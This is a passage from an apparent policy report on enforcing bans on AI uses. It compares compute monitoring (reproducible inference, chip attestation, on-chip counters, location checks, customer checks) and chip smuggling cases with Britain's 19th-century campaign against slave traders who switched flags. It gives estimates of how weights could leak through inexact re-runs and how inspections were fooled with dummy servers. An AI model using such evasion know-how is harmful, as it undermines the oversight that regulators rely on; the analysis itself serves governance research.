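Inexact re-runs are a bigger problem. The same model can give slightly different results on a second run, so the facility has to accept small differences, which could carry hidden information. In the paper's worst-case estimate, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

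The design also works only if data has no other way out of the building, and it does not cover undeclared computers, which require other methods. It is better suited to stopping the theft or secret export of a large model than to stopping a banned use whose result is tiny, such as a score out of ten for an employee.

More importantly for bans on use, a matching hash proves only that the operator told the truth about its work. An operator that declares that it runs an image service and stores every picture can pass every check, even if some of the pictures are illegal. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to judge whether declared work is lawful.

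### Attestation by protected hardware

Attestation reveals more about a computer's work, because the chip reports which software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is an approved version, then uses the key to sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. An inspector can check the signature without entering the building. Many chips, including Nvidia's H100, combine this with confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read them.

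In principle, attestation could prove that a particular model produced a particular output, or that an operator ran a safety test before release. This is useful for enforcing a ban on a named model, but less useful when the model has both lawful and unlawful uses. For example, a signed record that a chip ran a popular image generator does not show who appears in the image.

Ansari thinks attestation on existing commercial hardware is achievable in the near term, but that a version able to resist a hostile government still needs research. The H100's protection did not cover jobs spread over many chips, though Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation. The security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite 55 weaknesses that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features in 2024 alone. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture,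 and replacing 4 million H100s at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

For most of the EU's bans, commercial violators are a greater concern than hostile governments. Ansari distinguishes between commercial violators, well-funded private groups and states, and thinks current techniques could in principle handle the commercial violators, who mostly look for weak software and rarely attack a chip physically. For states, Ansari thinks it is enough that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find later.

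### Counters and switches on the chip

Under the most intrusive proposals, chips would measure or restrict their own work. In one design, a chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops part of the chip until it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Another design puts the AI chip and a separate supervising processor in a sealed case that erases its keys if somebody opens it. It would be cheaper to use the performance counters that chips already have, but manufacturers built those for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

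These are 3 of the many variants behind Ansari's list of 20 mechanisms, 7 for monitoring, 6 for verifying claims and 7 for enforcement. The ratings run from usable now to speculative, and a mechanism can have more than one rating if its versions differ:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' records; telling training from inference with the provider's cooperation; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; closing cloud accounts; export controls; licences based on self-reporting |
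| Near term | Telling training from inference when the operator resists; customer checks; chip registers; locating chips by software; attestation with commercial hardware; outside limits on the size of clusters; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip; attestation of AI workloads; proof of how a developer trained a model; sealed supervising processors; off-switches; remote disabling; licences that the hardware enforces |
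| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval; limits on links between chips, built into the chips |

The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Still, the ratings show fairly clearly that the methods that work today rely on a cooperative provider or an on-site inspector, and that the tools a treaty between rivals would need are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four more years to reach enough chips. If work began now, enough chips would have the controls between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

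A counter would still not reveal a banned use, because it measures only how much arithmetic a chip has done. Generating a nude picture of a neighbour can take exactly as much arithmetic as generating a birthday card. Ansari finds that mechanisms for governing inference are "almost entirely absent from the current literature".

An off-switch raises a different objection, because whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's computers. Nobody has worked out in detail how several governments would share approval.

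### The six layers

Because each method can miss violations, Baker and colleagues would combine six layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to check compliance by itself, so that a violator has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each catch a violation half the time, a violator escapes all three one time in eight.

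That arithmetic holds only if every layer covers the route the violator takes. Suppose a scheme has a 95% chance of finding secret work in a declared data centre but a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre. A sensible violator would build the secret data centre, so the scheme would have only a 20% chance of detecting the violation, and adding a fourth sensor to the declared site would not raise it.

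The layers that depend on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems, including how to build monitoring devices that both sides can trust. They also doubt that most layers would work on a small scale. A small deployment needs few people, so there may be nobody to report it, and it uses too little power to stand out. Only the chip features and the network taps might work at that scale, because they deal with the code and data directly.

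### The objection to reading content

A person or a program has to examine an output to decide whether it is illegal. On a general AI service, that means going through medical questions, love letters, business plans and family photographs, nearly all of them lawful. Traffic fingerprinting also requires the operator to store what customers send and receive, perhaps for a year, whereas some AI companies now let customers choose to have nothing kept. Storing this material is risky because it would attract thieves and police investigating other crimes.

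Supporters of monitoring reply that no human needs to read the content. A program that both sides had examined could check it and release only a pass-or-fail verdict, as in the neutral data centre proposed for treaty inspections. Here the program would run inside protected hardware, and a signature would show that the verdict came from that program. Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests on a model, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

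The privacy-preserving check works only if the hardware resists tampering by the building's owners and the program receives the real data. An operator could submit a clean set of pictures and withhold the rest. Preventing that also requires the accounting or the fingerprints, so the check does not replace the other monitoring.

It also assumes that a program can recognise the offence. This is realistic for known images of child abuse, because a computer can compare files with a list. For a sexual picture of an adult, the program would have to determine whether the person is real and whether she agreed. It would need photographs for comparison to establish that she is real, and scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database is one of the EU's nine banned practices. Her consent may be recorded in an email, or not recorded at all. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents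 might eventually do this sort of open-ended checking and then have their memory wiped. That is more plausible now than when they wrote in 2025, but an agent still could not verify unrecorded consent.

False flags are an even bigger problem here than with possession offences, because a smaller share of the material is illegal. If a service makes 10 million images a day, 100 of them illegal, a program that flags 99% of illegal images and 1% of lawful ones will flag 99 illegal images and about 100,000 lawful ones. A person should check each flagged image before anyone loses an account or gets a visit from the police, but that means strangers would look at about 100,000 private pictures a day. A verdict-only system therefore protects privacy only if the program makes hardly any mistakes or if nobody acts on what it finds.

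Even if the program is accurate, whoever writes its test could misuse it. A small change would let a system that searches everyone's outputs for illegal images search them for insults to the president, and a repressive government would need only a "fail" result attached to a customer's name to identify a critic. Letting the operator and outside experts inspect each version of the program would help, as would a legal limit on what it may look for. But both safeguards depend on the government obeying its own law, which encryption cannot guarantee.

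An organisation can more easily prove that it ran an approved program than that it never ran a forbidden one. For example, an employer could use attestation to show that its call-recording system runs a version without emotion scoring, and no one would have to listen to the calls. This would make it harder to lie about that system, though the employer could still run a second one on another computer.

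### What monitoring could do in the four cases

These methods work best against the organisation that rents chips abroad. If it trains a large model, the provider's records will show a long, heavy job, power readings can confirm that the job is training, and chip-hour accounting limits how much computing the organisation can do undetected. All of this requires the host country's cooperation. If the organisation only runs a finished model, it will look to the provider much like any other inference customer.

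A firm that sells sexual images may use little computing. If a chip takes five seconds to make a picture, it can make about 17,000 a day. No accounting scheme would detect that one chip among 10,000 others. Monitoring is more useful after an investigator has found the firm by ordinary means, because the hosting company's records can then show when the firm operated and how many chips it used, and stored outputs could show what it sold.

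Measuring power or traffic is almost useless for detecting the employer who scores staff for irritation, because the software needs very little computing and its work resembles lawful speech processing. A regulator would learn more from the office records, or from asking for an attestation as part of an audit.

Monitoring does not reach the home user, who has no cloud provider and whose graphics card is not on any register. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so lowering their threshold from thousands of AI chips to a few dozen would mean checking that nobody was secretly stockpiling gaming cards. To detect one person making images on one card, a government would need a monitor in every graphics card sold and a program to examine every image the card produced, in millions of homes where nobody has done anything wrong. Even then,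 cards already sold would not have the monitor.

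## How violators move to jurisdictions that do not enforce

A cloud provider's records or a power meter help a regulator only if the government where the computer is located cooperates, so violators can look for a government that doesn't. Slave traders looked for one by changing their ships' flags, because a ship's flag determined which warships could stop it and what evidence a court would accept against it.

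### The flags in order

Martinez sorted the known slaving voyages between 1815 and 1865 by the country where each ship was registered. Slavers tended to leave a flag soon after Britain gained the power to act against it:

| Period | Flags that slavers favoured | Why they left |
|---|---|---|
| To 1831 | French, among others | France grants a right of search |
| To 1835 | Spanish | Spain accepts the equipment clause |
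| 1835–39 | Portuguese | Britain starts seizing Portuguese slavers without Portugal's consent |
| From 1839 | Increasingly none | |
| 1850s to 1862 | American or none, on the last voyages to Cuba | The United States grants a right of search |

The switch to Portuguese papers was easy partly because the Portuguese consul in Havana issued them to slave ships. Lisbon revoked his authority after Britain complained.

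Any navy could board a slave ship that sailed without a flag, but the ship's crew had no home country to prosecute them. In the 1840s the mixed courts gained the power to hold crews until their own governments could try them, and Martinez suspects that this made sailing without a nationality more attractive.

The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because the trade as a whole was growing in the late 1830s and traffic under the Portuguese flag might have risen anyway. Some ships also carried several flags, so a count by registration can miss the flag a captain raised when a cruiser approached.

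The break-even formula shows how much a safe flag was worth. A trader under a flag that the navy can search expects to make (1 − p)R − C − pF, where p is the chance of capture, R the revenue from a completed voyage, C his outlay and F the fine. Under a flag the navy can't search, he expects R − C, less the price of the papers. He gains by switching if the papers cost less than p(R + F). If R is twice C, the navy catches one ship in five and there is no fine, he would pay up to 40% of his outlay for safe papers. If the navy doubles its capture rate under the other flags, he would pay up to 80% and still make a profit. As long as any safe flag remains, better patrols mostly raise the value of its papers.

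### Two flags on one voyage

Some slavers used two flags on the same voyage. For many years American law did not cover a ship that was equipped for slaving but had no captives aboard. A slaver could therefore sail to Africa under American colours, which kept British officers off the ship, and an American warship that stopped it would find no offence. Once the captives were aboard, the crew raised another flag for the crossing, because American law treated slave trading as piracy and punished it with death. British judges in Sierra Leone reported in 1842 that the practice was common.

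A British officer who suspected a ship of flying a false flag could try to visit it, a much smaller power than searching it. Allain (2006), in *Fydor Martens and the Question of Slavery at the Brussels Conference*, describes the instructions Britain and France gave their navies in 1859. If a merchant ship showed no flag, the warship could fire a blank, then a shot aimed to miss. Once the ship raised a flag, the warship had no authority over it unless there was serious doubt about its nationality. In that case an officer could board and read the papers that proved its nationality, but he could not ask about the cargo or look in the hold. Read literally, the instructions required him to leave a ship full of captives if its papers were in order. Instructions from 1867 limited him to a short list of documents. If he found the flag false, he escorted the ship to the nearest port where an official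 of the flag state could rule on it.

The United States objected even to visits. Its Supreme Court had held in 1825 that a country could give up the slave trade only for its own people, and that no country's courts enforce another's criminal law. After months of angry letters between the British and American governments, the Admiralty told its commanders in December 1841 not to visit American ships, even ones with captives aboard. They could still board a ship if they had reason to think its American flag was false, but they had to report every boarding to London immediately. An officer therefore had to conclude that a ship was not American before he could read the papers that would settle the question.

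### The *Maria da Gloria*

A ship could also escape because its papers were from one country and its owner lived in another. The *Maria da Gloria* flew the Portuguese flag and had Portuguese papers, but belonged to a merchant in Rio de Janeiro. The court in Sierra Leone released it because of where the navy had captured it. According to *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, the ship loaded its captives in Angola around 26 October 1833, without the royal passport that lawful Portuguese slavers needed.

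Britain had separate treaties with Brazil and Portugal, and the outcome depended on which one applied. Brazil had by then outlawed the whole trade, so a court could condemn a Brazilian ship caught with captives. The Portuguese treaty did not allow captures south of the equator, and the navy had captured this ship off Rio.

The court in Rio relied on the ship's papers and declined the case. The Portuguese seats on the court in Sierra Leone were vacant, so the British officials sat alone, and they also treated the ship as Portuguese. Five captives died in harbour there, in addition to those who had died on the way. After returning the ship to its owner, the officials wrote to London that "as men, our feelings have been greatly distressed".

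The ship took 240 captives back to Brazil, while 64 who were too sick to travel stayed in Sierra Leone. A Brazilian law of 1831 entitled the 240 to freedom, which they eventually received on paper. By then most were on plantations, where their freedom was practically impossible to enforce.

Both courts applied their treaties defensibly, so neither could condemn the ship. In response, the Foreign Office decided in October 1834 to go by the owner's residence instead of the ship's papers.

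### How much the American flag mattered

People disagreed at the time about how much the American flag protected the trade, and the evidence is still mixed. Commodore Hotham thought the lack of a search treaty with the United States was a serious problem. Lord Palmerston told a Commons committee that the lack of this treaty would not defeat the patrols if every other country joined in. He thought the trade would be "practically extinct" if Spain and Brazil honestly kept their treaties.

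The historian W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in 1896 that the American ban of 1807 "came very near being a dead letter", but in Martinez's figures the American flag never dominated the trade between 1830 and 1850. She considers claims of its heavy use in the later years somewhat exaggerated. The American navy also captured 103 slave ships between 1837 and 1862, mostly after 1842. But her figures are weakest on the use of the American flag, because a ship that flew it only on the way to Africa might be recorded under another flag or none.

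The slave trade to Brazil ended in the early 1850s, when British officers still had no right to search American ships, but the trade to Cuba ended soon after they gained that right. Martinez infers that American participation may not have been necessary to end the slave trade but was probably sufficient. The inference from Brazil is more convincing, because several other things also changed in Cuba in the 1860s. A flag that protected a trader from search was useful only while he had somewhere to land his captives, so Palmerston was probably right that Spain and Brazil mattered more.

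### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy was to judge a ship's nationality by where its owner lived, because this needed no new treaty. Around 1840 the court in Sierra Leone condemned several ships that flew the American flag, on the ground that they were really Spanish, and Martinez notes that hardly anyone objected. The United States sometimes helped. In 1839 British officers took two captured ships flying American flags, the *Eagle* and the *Clara*, to New York. The American Attorney General concluded that they were Spanish, his government declined to try them, and the court in Sierra Leone condemned both. But the rule worked only if the court could find out who the owner was, and it did not apply to slavers who really were American.

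Unilateral seizure was more powerful and far riskier. The 1817 treaty let Portuguese subjects trade only between Portugal's own possessions south of the equator. Britain argued that Portugal had no colonies left in the Americas after Brazil became independent, so every transatlantic slaving voyage under its flag was illegal. In 1839 Parliament authorised British courts to condemn Portuguese slave ships on that basis. The House of Lords had at first rejected the bill, partly because the Duke of Wellington and others feared that it would bring the country to the brink of war. Palmerston wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", since several of its colonies would suit Britain well. Portugal called the act "a gross usurpation of power" but did not fight. In 1842 it signed a stronger treaty and then began to seize slave ships and prosecute their crews itself.

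The Aberdeen Act of 1845 did the same to Brazil, with poorer results. The treaty behind the British-Brazilian courts had expired, so Britain relied on another treaty in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading as piracy, a crime for which any country may seize a ship. Captures rose sharply. In the first half of 1848, the British court on St Helena heard 33 cases, 19 involving Brazilian ships and 14 involving ships without papers. But imports of captives into Brazil also rose, because Britain had removed its tariffs on Brazilian sugar and planters wanted more labour. The trade collapsed only after British warships attacked slavers inside Brazilian harbours in 1850 and Brazil began to enforce its own law.

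Martinez considers both of Britain's legal arguments debatable. They succeeded because neither Portugal nor Brazil could risk a war with Britain. Britain never tried the same thing with the United States, and by 1860 it was doing very little to stop the slave trade to Cuba, partly because it feared giving the Americans an excuse to annex the island.

Joint cruising, which British and American naval officers agreed on in 1840, offended national pride the least because each country dealt with its own ships. For a short time, British crews also took captured American slavers to American ports, where courts condemned some of the ships. The British commander, William Tucker, believed that knowing American warships were on the coast had discouraged many slavers from raising the American flag, although the warships never stayed long. But after the American government disavowed the agreement in 1841,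 American courts began refusing to condemn ships that the British had captured.

The 1862 treaty removed the last flag that protected slave traders. William Seward, the American secretary of state, wanted the proposal to look American, so the British helped invent a correspondence that made it seem so. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because falling sugar prices also helped end the Cuban trade, by making captives less valuable to planters. But the formula suggests why removing the last flag could matter more than removing any earlier one. Traders moved to another flag after each earlier treaty, but after 1862 they had none left to buy.

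Shipowners today can use flags of convenience by registering their ships in countries such as Liberia and Panama, which accept owners with little connection to them. In 2004 the United States signed an agreement with Liberia on ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or materials for them. American officials ask Liberia to confirm that a ship is on its register and to permit a boarding. If Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, the officials may treat its silence as consent. Liberia has the first right to try the case but can waive it. Panama signed a similar agreement that year. Treating silence as consent works well when a flag state is slow or short of staff, but not when it objects, because it can refuse before the deadline.

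### Renting chips abroad

An organisation that wants to run a banned model can rent chips in another country, upload the weights and send its requests over the internet, without needing a ship or a consul. It may then fall into a gap between two laws, as the *Maria da Gloria* did. For example, if its home country regulates only computers on its own territory and the host country regulates only companies registered there, neither law applies, even though each is reasonable on its own.

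The EU's AI Act avoids much of this gap in the way the Foreign Office recommended in 1834, by applying to a European company wherever its machines are. Evidence is still difficult to get, because a European regulator may have to ask a foreign government for the rental records, whereas a court in Sierra Leone had the ship in its harbour.

An agreement with deemed consent could help here. The regulator would ask the host government to have a data centre preserve a customer's records. If the host government did not reply within a few hours, the data centre would have to preserve them, and the two governments could decide later who may read them. The time limit would have to be short because an operator can delete records much faster than a crew could dispose of a slave deck.

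### Shell buyers and smuggled chips

The best current evidence on how people get restricted AI hardware across borders comes from American export controls. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. This requirement restricts who may have the chips, not how they use them, but smugglers evade it in much the way that slavers evaded the search treaties.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, describes five prosecutions with 14 defendants. Only some have pleaded guilty, so some of the details here are allegations. In a Tampa case, the buyer was a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In Houston, they say, a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods under a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN".

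In a Los Angeles case similar to the two-flag voyage, shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not then require a licence, so the paperwork looked valid on departure. In *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, Uko (2026) reports an arrest in what may be the same case. The arrest concerned 300 million dollars' worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China through those two countries.

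The largest case involves servers from a company widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people in March with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. One of them, the Taiwanese broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

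The indictment in that case also shows how weak an inspection can be. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. That December, just before a visit by the US Commerce Department, a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another.

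Taiwan has also acted. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people and alleged that 74 of a batch of 130 servers had entered China. This resembles joint cruising because each government prosecutes within its own jurisdiction.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved in total. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide for the same reason that historians struggle to count slavers that left no record. The prosecutions suggest that the low end is too low. One prosecuted scheme involved 2.5 billion dollars, enough to buy about 83,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each, although it ran for more than a year and servers contain other expensive parts.

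In the American government's latest response, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that exporting advanced chips to the transit countries of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. As Britain did with its acts of 1839 and 1845, a powerful country is acting without waiting for others to agree. The United States has a better claim to do so, because it is regulating its own exports rather than seizing foreign ships.

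Violators could use the exemption as slave traders used a safe flag. Ten days after the announcement, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relayed a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia. Such companies could qualify if the exemption depends only on where the buyer has its headquarters, and not on who owns it. The judges in Rio made a similar mistake when they relied on the *Maria da Gloria*'s papers and ignored its owner.

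### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this: inspecting sites, collecting written assurances from companies, and having the chip respond to a signal.

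The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply in under 26 milliseconds. A slow or missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may be congested or the chip unplugged. The rule must therefore set a limit on how long an owner may go without a timely reply before officials assume the chip has been smuggled.

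A location check would have been hard to fool with dummies and a hair dryer, because a dummy cannot sign anything and a key cannot be peeled off like a label. But like the visits of 1859, the check establishes only whether the papers are true. It does not show what the chip is computing or who is renting it, so a smuggler who can no longer ship a chip to China can lease it to a Chinese customer without moving it.

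Whether the industry can do this soon is in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Foster has an interest in saying so, he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters. His account is still plausible, because the method needs only a key, a clock and a network connection.

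In mid-November the bill was one of three chip security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the department can choose one method from a list of about four. If it chooses inspections, they only have to be "periodic". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for a visit they expect. The Super Micro indictment supports her objection, since the stickers were allegedly moved the night before such a visit.

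### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check is closer to the residence rule, because the seller has to find out who is behind the name on the contract. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes an order by President Biden that required American cloud companies to run these checks, partly to learn whether foreign customers were training AI models in American data centres. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules.

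Janford Realtor would probably have passed a check on identity alone, since it had a name and an apparently ordinary line of business. A seller would have had to ask why an estate agent needed a large number of AI chips, and then check whether it sold any property. Banks ask similar questions about large payments. Such checks take time and require honest customers to give up some privacy, and a small firm with an unusual but lawful project might struggle to satisfy a cautious seller.

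If nine out of ten cloud companies check their customers carefully, a violator will rent from the tenth, just as slavers bought Portuguese papers after 1835. Other governments may also refuse to join in enforcement for political reasons. Bernabei and colleagues quote the French AI Commission's complaint that Biden's order helped reinforce "American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Britain's search treaties met similar suspicion.

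### What crosses a border quickly and what doesn't

The greatest difference from the slave trade is speed. Every slaver had to cross an ocean with the evidence on board, and the prize crew of the *Maria da Gloria* needed 46 days to reach a different court. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, and a request to a model on another continent usually arrives in a fraction of a second. No customs officer sees either. If a host country starts to enforce a ban, a tenant with a recent copy of its work can continue in another country the same day, provided it has found chips to rent.

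No treaty could eliminate every safe jurisdiction for model weights that are already public, because a single country that declines to enforce is enough to host them. A home user doesn't need a foreign host, because he can run the model on his own computer. A firm that sells sexual images can move its servers abroad fairly easily, although it still has to reach customers in countries that ban its business. An employer is much less mobile. It can run emotion-recognition software on a foreign computer, but the staff whose voices it scores and the managers who use the scores remain in the call centre.

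Chips, like ships, are physical objects. Someone has to make them, pack them, fly them to their destination and install them in a building with enough electricity and cooling. At an assumed 10 kilowatts each, the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro case would draw about 21 megawatts, as much as a small town, wherever they ended up. Moving them took freight companies, warehouses and false labels, which left the evidence that prosecutors are now using.

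A government that exports chips has the most influence before they leave. Once the chips are installed in a country that refuses inspections, the exporting government can withhold new chips and repairs, but it can't search the data centre. It could instead make export licences conditional on checks of where the chips are, checks on the customers who rent them, and access to rental records. The host country would have to accept these conditions to get the chips, much as Brazil accepted a search treaty to get British recognition. This would work only while buyers had no good alternative supplier, and it wouldn't cover chips already abroad.

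## Paying informants and enforcement officers

Smuggling captives or computer chips takes many helpers, and a government can pay one of them for information. Britain paid informants in New York, Brazil and Cuba to help stop the slave trade. It also paid its naval crews for each capture, at rates that sometimes encouraged the wrong behavior.

### Emilio Sanchez in New York

In the 1850s about a dozen slave traders from Portugal, Brazil and Angola, who became known as the Portuguese Company, set up in Manhattan posing as ordinary merchants. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How a Cuban Spy Sabotaged New York’s Thriving, Illicit Slave Trade*, more than 400 slave ships sailed from American ports and carried close to 200,000 captives across the Atlantic, mainly to Cuba. The British consul in New York, Edward Archibald, sometimes heard about a voyage but thought it "worse than useless" to tell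 the local authorities, several of whom took bribes.

In 1859 Archibald hired Emilio Sanchez, a Cuban sugar importer and ship dealer who worked in the same part of Lower Manhattan as the slave traders. Sanchez had lost money and his good name in one of their failed voyages, but said he hadn't known the voyage's purpose. Archibald questioned him and believed him. He offered Sanchez £400 a year, plus bonuses for captures that resulted from his information.

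Sanchez talked with sailors, merchants and caulkers on the docks, searched a dozen newspapers for arrivals and departures, and got his brother to write to him about the trade in Cuba. He sent Archibald the names of ships, owners and captains, sometimes in several letters a week. In 1859, for example, he reported that the whaler *Laurens* was really a slave ship with a Portuguese owner. He often wrote in cipher and never signed his name. Within months he had reported on 50 vessels, and over his whole time as a spy he reported four in every five slaving voyages that crossed the Atlantic.

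His letters took about ten weeks to reach the squadron off the Congo River. They went by steamship to London, where the Foreign Office and the Admiralty read them, and then by another steamer to the squadron. The letters were still useful because sailing ships were slow and Sanchez often reported a ship before it left. Suppose a slaver took eight weeks to reach the Congo and two more to load. A letter posted on the day it sailed would arrive as the ship was leaving Africa, but one posted three weeks earlier would give the navy three weeks to look for the ship.

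The *Pamphylia*, which the Portuguese Company had bought in Boston, slipped past the British on its way to the Congo in late 1859 and loaded more than 600 people. As it headed back to sea, the commander of a British cruiser recognised it from Sanchez's information and fired on it until it surrendered.

The navy captured about 30 ships using his information. Smithsonian magazine credits him with saving about 20,000 people from the crossing, but that is probably too high, because traders who lost an empty ship could send another for the same captives. Britain also sent many of the people on the captured ships to the Caribbean as indentured labourers instead of freeing them at once.

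Sanchez's salary for three years came to about £1,200, or £40 per captured ship before bonuses. The Civil War Monitor's *The Last Slave Ships (2020)*, a review of John Harris's book about the New York trade, quotes a British view that a few thousand pounds spent on spies would be less than a third of a cruiser's annual upkeep and do more good than six cruisers. This comparison somewhat undervalues the cruisers, since a spy in New York couldn't stop a ship. The reviewer thinks Sanchez had only a minor effect on the trade as a whole, which is reasonable, but 30 captured ships is a large return on one man's salary.

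In 1862 the United States agreed to let British officers search its ships, and Britain no longer needed Sanchez. It refused to pay him everything it owed and ended the arrangement. He could hardly have sued without revealing what he had done. He went back to being a merchant and never spoke publicly about his work as a spy.

### Informants in Brazil and Cuba

Pessoa's *Alcoforado como guia* describes Joaquim de Paula Guedes Alcoforado, Britain's main informant in Brazil, as a reformed slave trader who knew the landing places along the coast around Rio. Britain paid him more than £5,000 over 1850 and 1851, roughly six times Sanchez's salary, and another £2,000 in 1852.

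In 1850 Brazil had started to enforce its own ban, and its ministers wanted to know how the British envoy, James Hudson, learned about slave landings before they did. Hudson put them in touch with his informant, Alcoforado, on condition that they protect the man, whose life was in danger. After three months they gave Alcoforado £2,500. Lord Palmerston thought Hudson should never have revealed the name to a government that was still divided over the slave trade. Nelson (2015) concludes in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World* that this fear proved unfounded.

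Alcoforado was probably worth the money, because Brazilian police could act on his tips without waiting ten weeks for a cruiser. But he may have been risky to employ. In May 1849 his steamer arrived at Santos with two major slave traders among its three passengers, and Pessoa suspects he was still connected with the trade. Nelson thinks he was almost certainly working for Britain by then. If both are right, Britain was paying an active participant in the trade, and his involvement may be why he knew so much.

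Britain also paid the captain of the port of Rio, journalists and a member of parliament. Early in 1850 Hudson proposed to spend £5,000 to £7,000 a year on officials, pilots and "men of independent means" along 300 miles of coast, and Palmerston approved. Slave dealers were already bribing some of these people, so Britain had to outbid the dealers.

The official reward in Brazil was too small to outbid the slave traders. Nelson gives it as 30 milreis for each captive seized. According to Alcoforado's report of 1853, justices of the peace in the mid-1830s took 10.8% of the value of each captive landed. The lowest price in the estate purchase book that William Gladstone quoted to Parliament was 300 milreis, which would make a justice's share about 32 milreis. A justice could therefore earn slightly more by keeping quiet, and could do so without making enemies of the local slave traders.

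Under a royal order of 1826, Spain offered freedom to any slave who reported an illegal landing, but it offered no money to other informants. Informing was also dangerous. In 1848 Juan Manuel Besamillas, a mate on a slave ship, denounced his own voyage after the authorities promised him a pardon. The local governor removed 130 captives from the ship. The authorities then arrested Besamillas despite their promise. Three years later he was still in prison, and the captain had escaped to New York.

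Besamillas said his employers had cheated him of his wages, and Spanish officials argued against rewarding people twice, once for landing slaves and again for denouncing the landing. But an informant who knows the details of a crime has often taken part in it. If a government promises not to punish such people and then does, others will probably not come forward.

### Rival networks and false reports

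The slave traders had informants too. In 1842 two slave ships near Cabinda, on the African coast, received a warning before HMS *Waterwitch* approached. Manoel Pinto da Fonseca, one of the biggest traders in Rio, threatened to get an informant dismissed from the customs house. Another customs house informant, Antonio José Mesquita, turned out to have given instructions for poisoning British crews with arsenic in the wine or brandy they drank after a capture.

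Traders also made honest information misleading. They renamed ships, so a newspaper listed the *Brilhante* as the *Veloz* when it left for Africa in 1838. Letters found on another ship used "elephant teeth" to mean captives. Even the British commissioners in Havana, who had many sources, added a third to their count of landings to allow for those they had missed.

Officials who did not want to act could always say a report was false. When British consuls in Cuba reported a landing, the local authorities often investigated and found nothing, which might mean the report was wrong, the traders had hidden the captives in time, or the investigators had taken a bribe. In 1865 Consul Robert Bunch defended one report by saying he had heard it from many sources, "each independent of the other". Their agreement was good evidence only if they really were independent, since many people repeating the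 same rumour add little to a single report.

Sanchez's contract discouraged false reports fairly well. The salary gave him a steady income when few ships were leaving, and the bonuses depended on captures, so he earned nothing extra by inventing a slave ship. Paying him for each tip would have been simpler, but it would have rewarded him for reporting every ship that left for Africa.

### What naval crews earned from a capture

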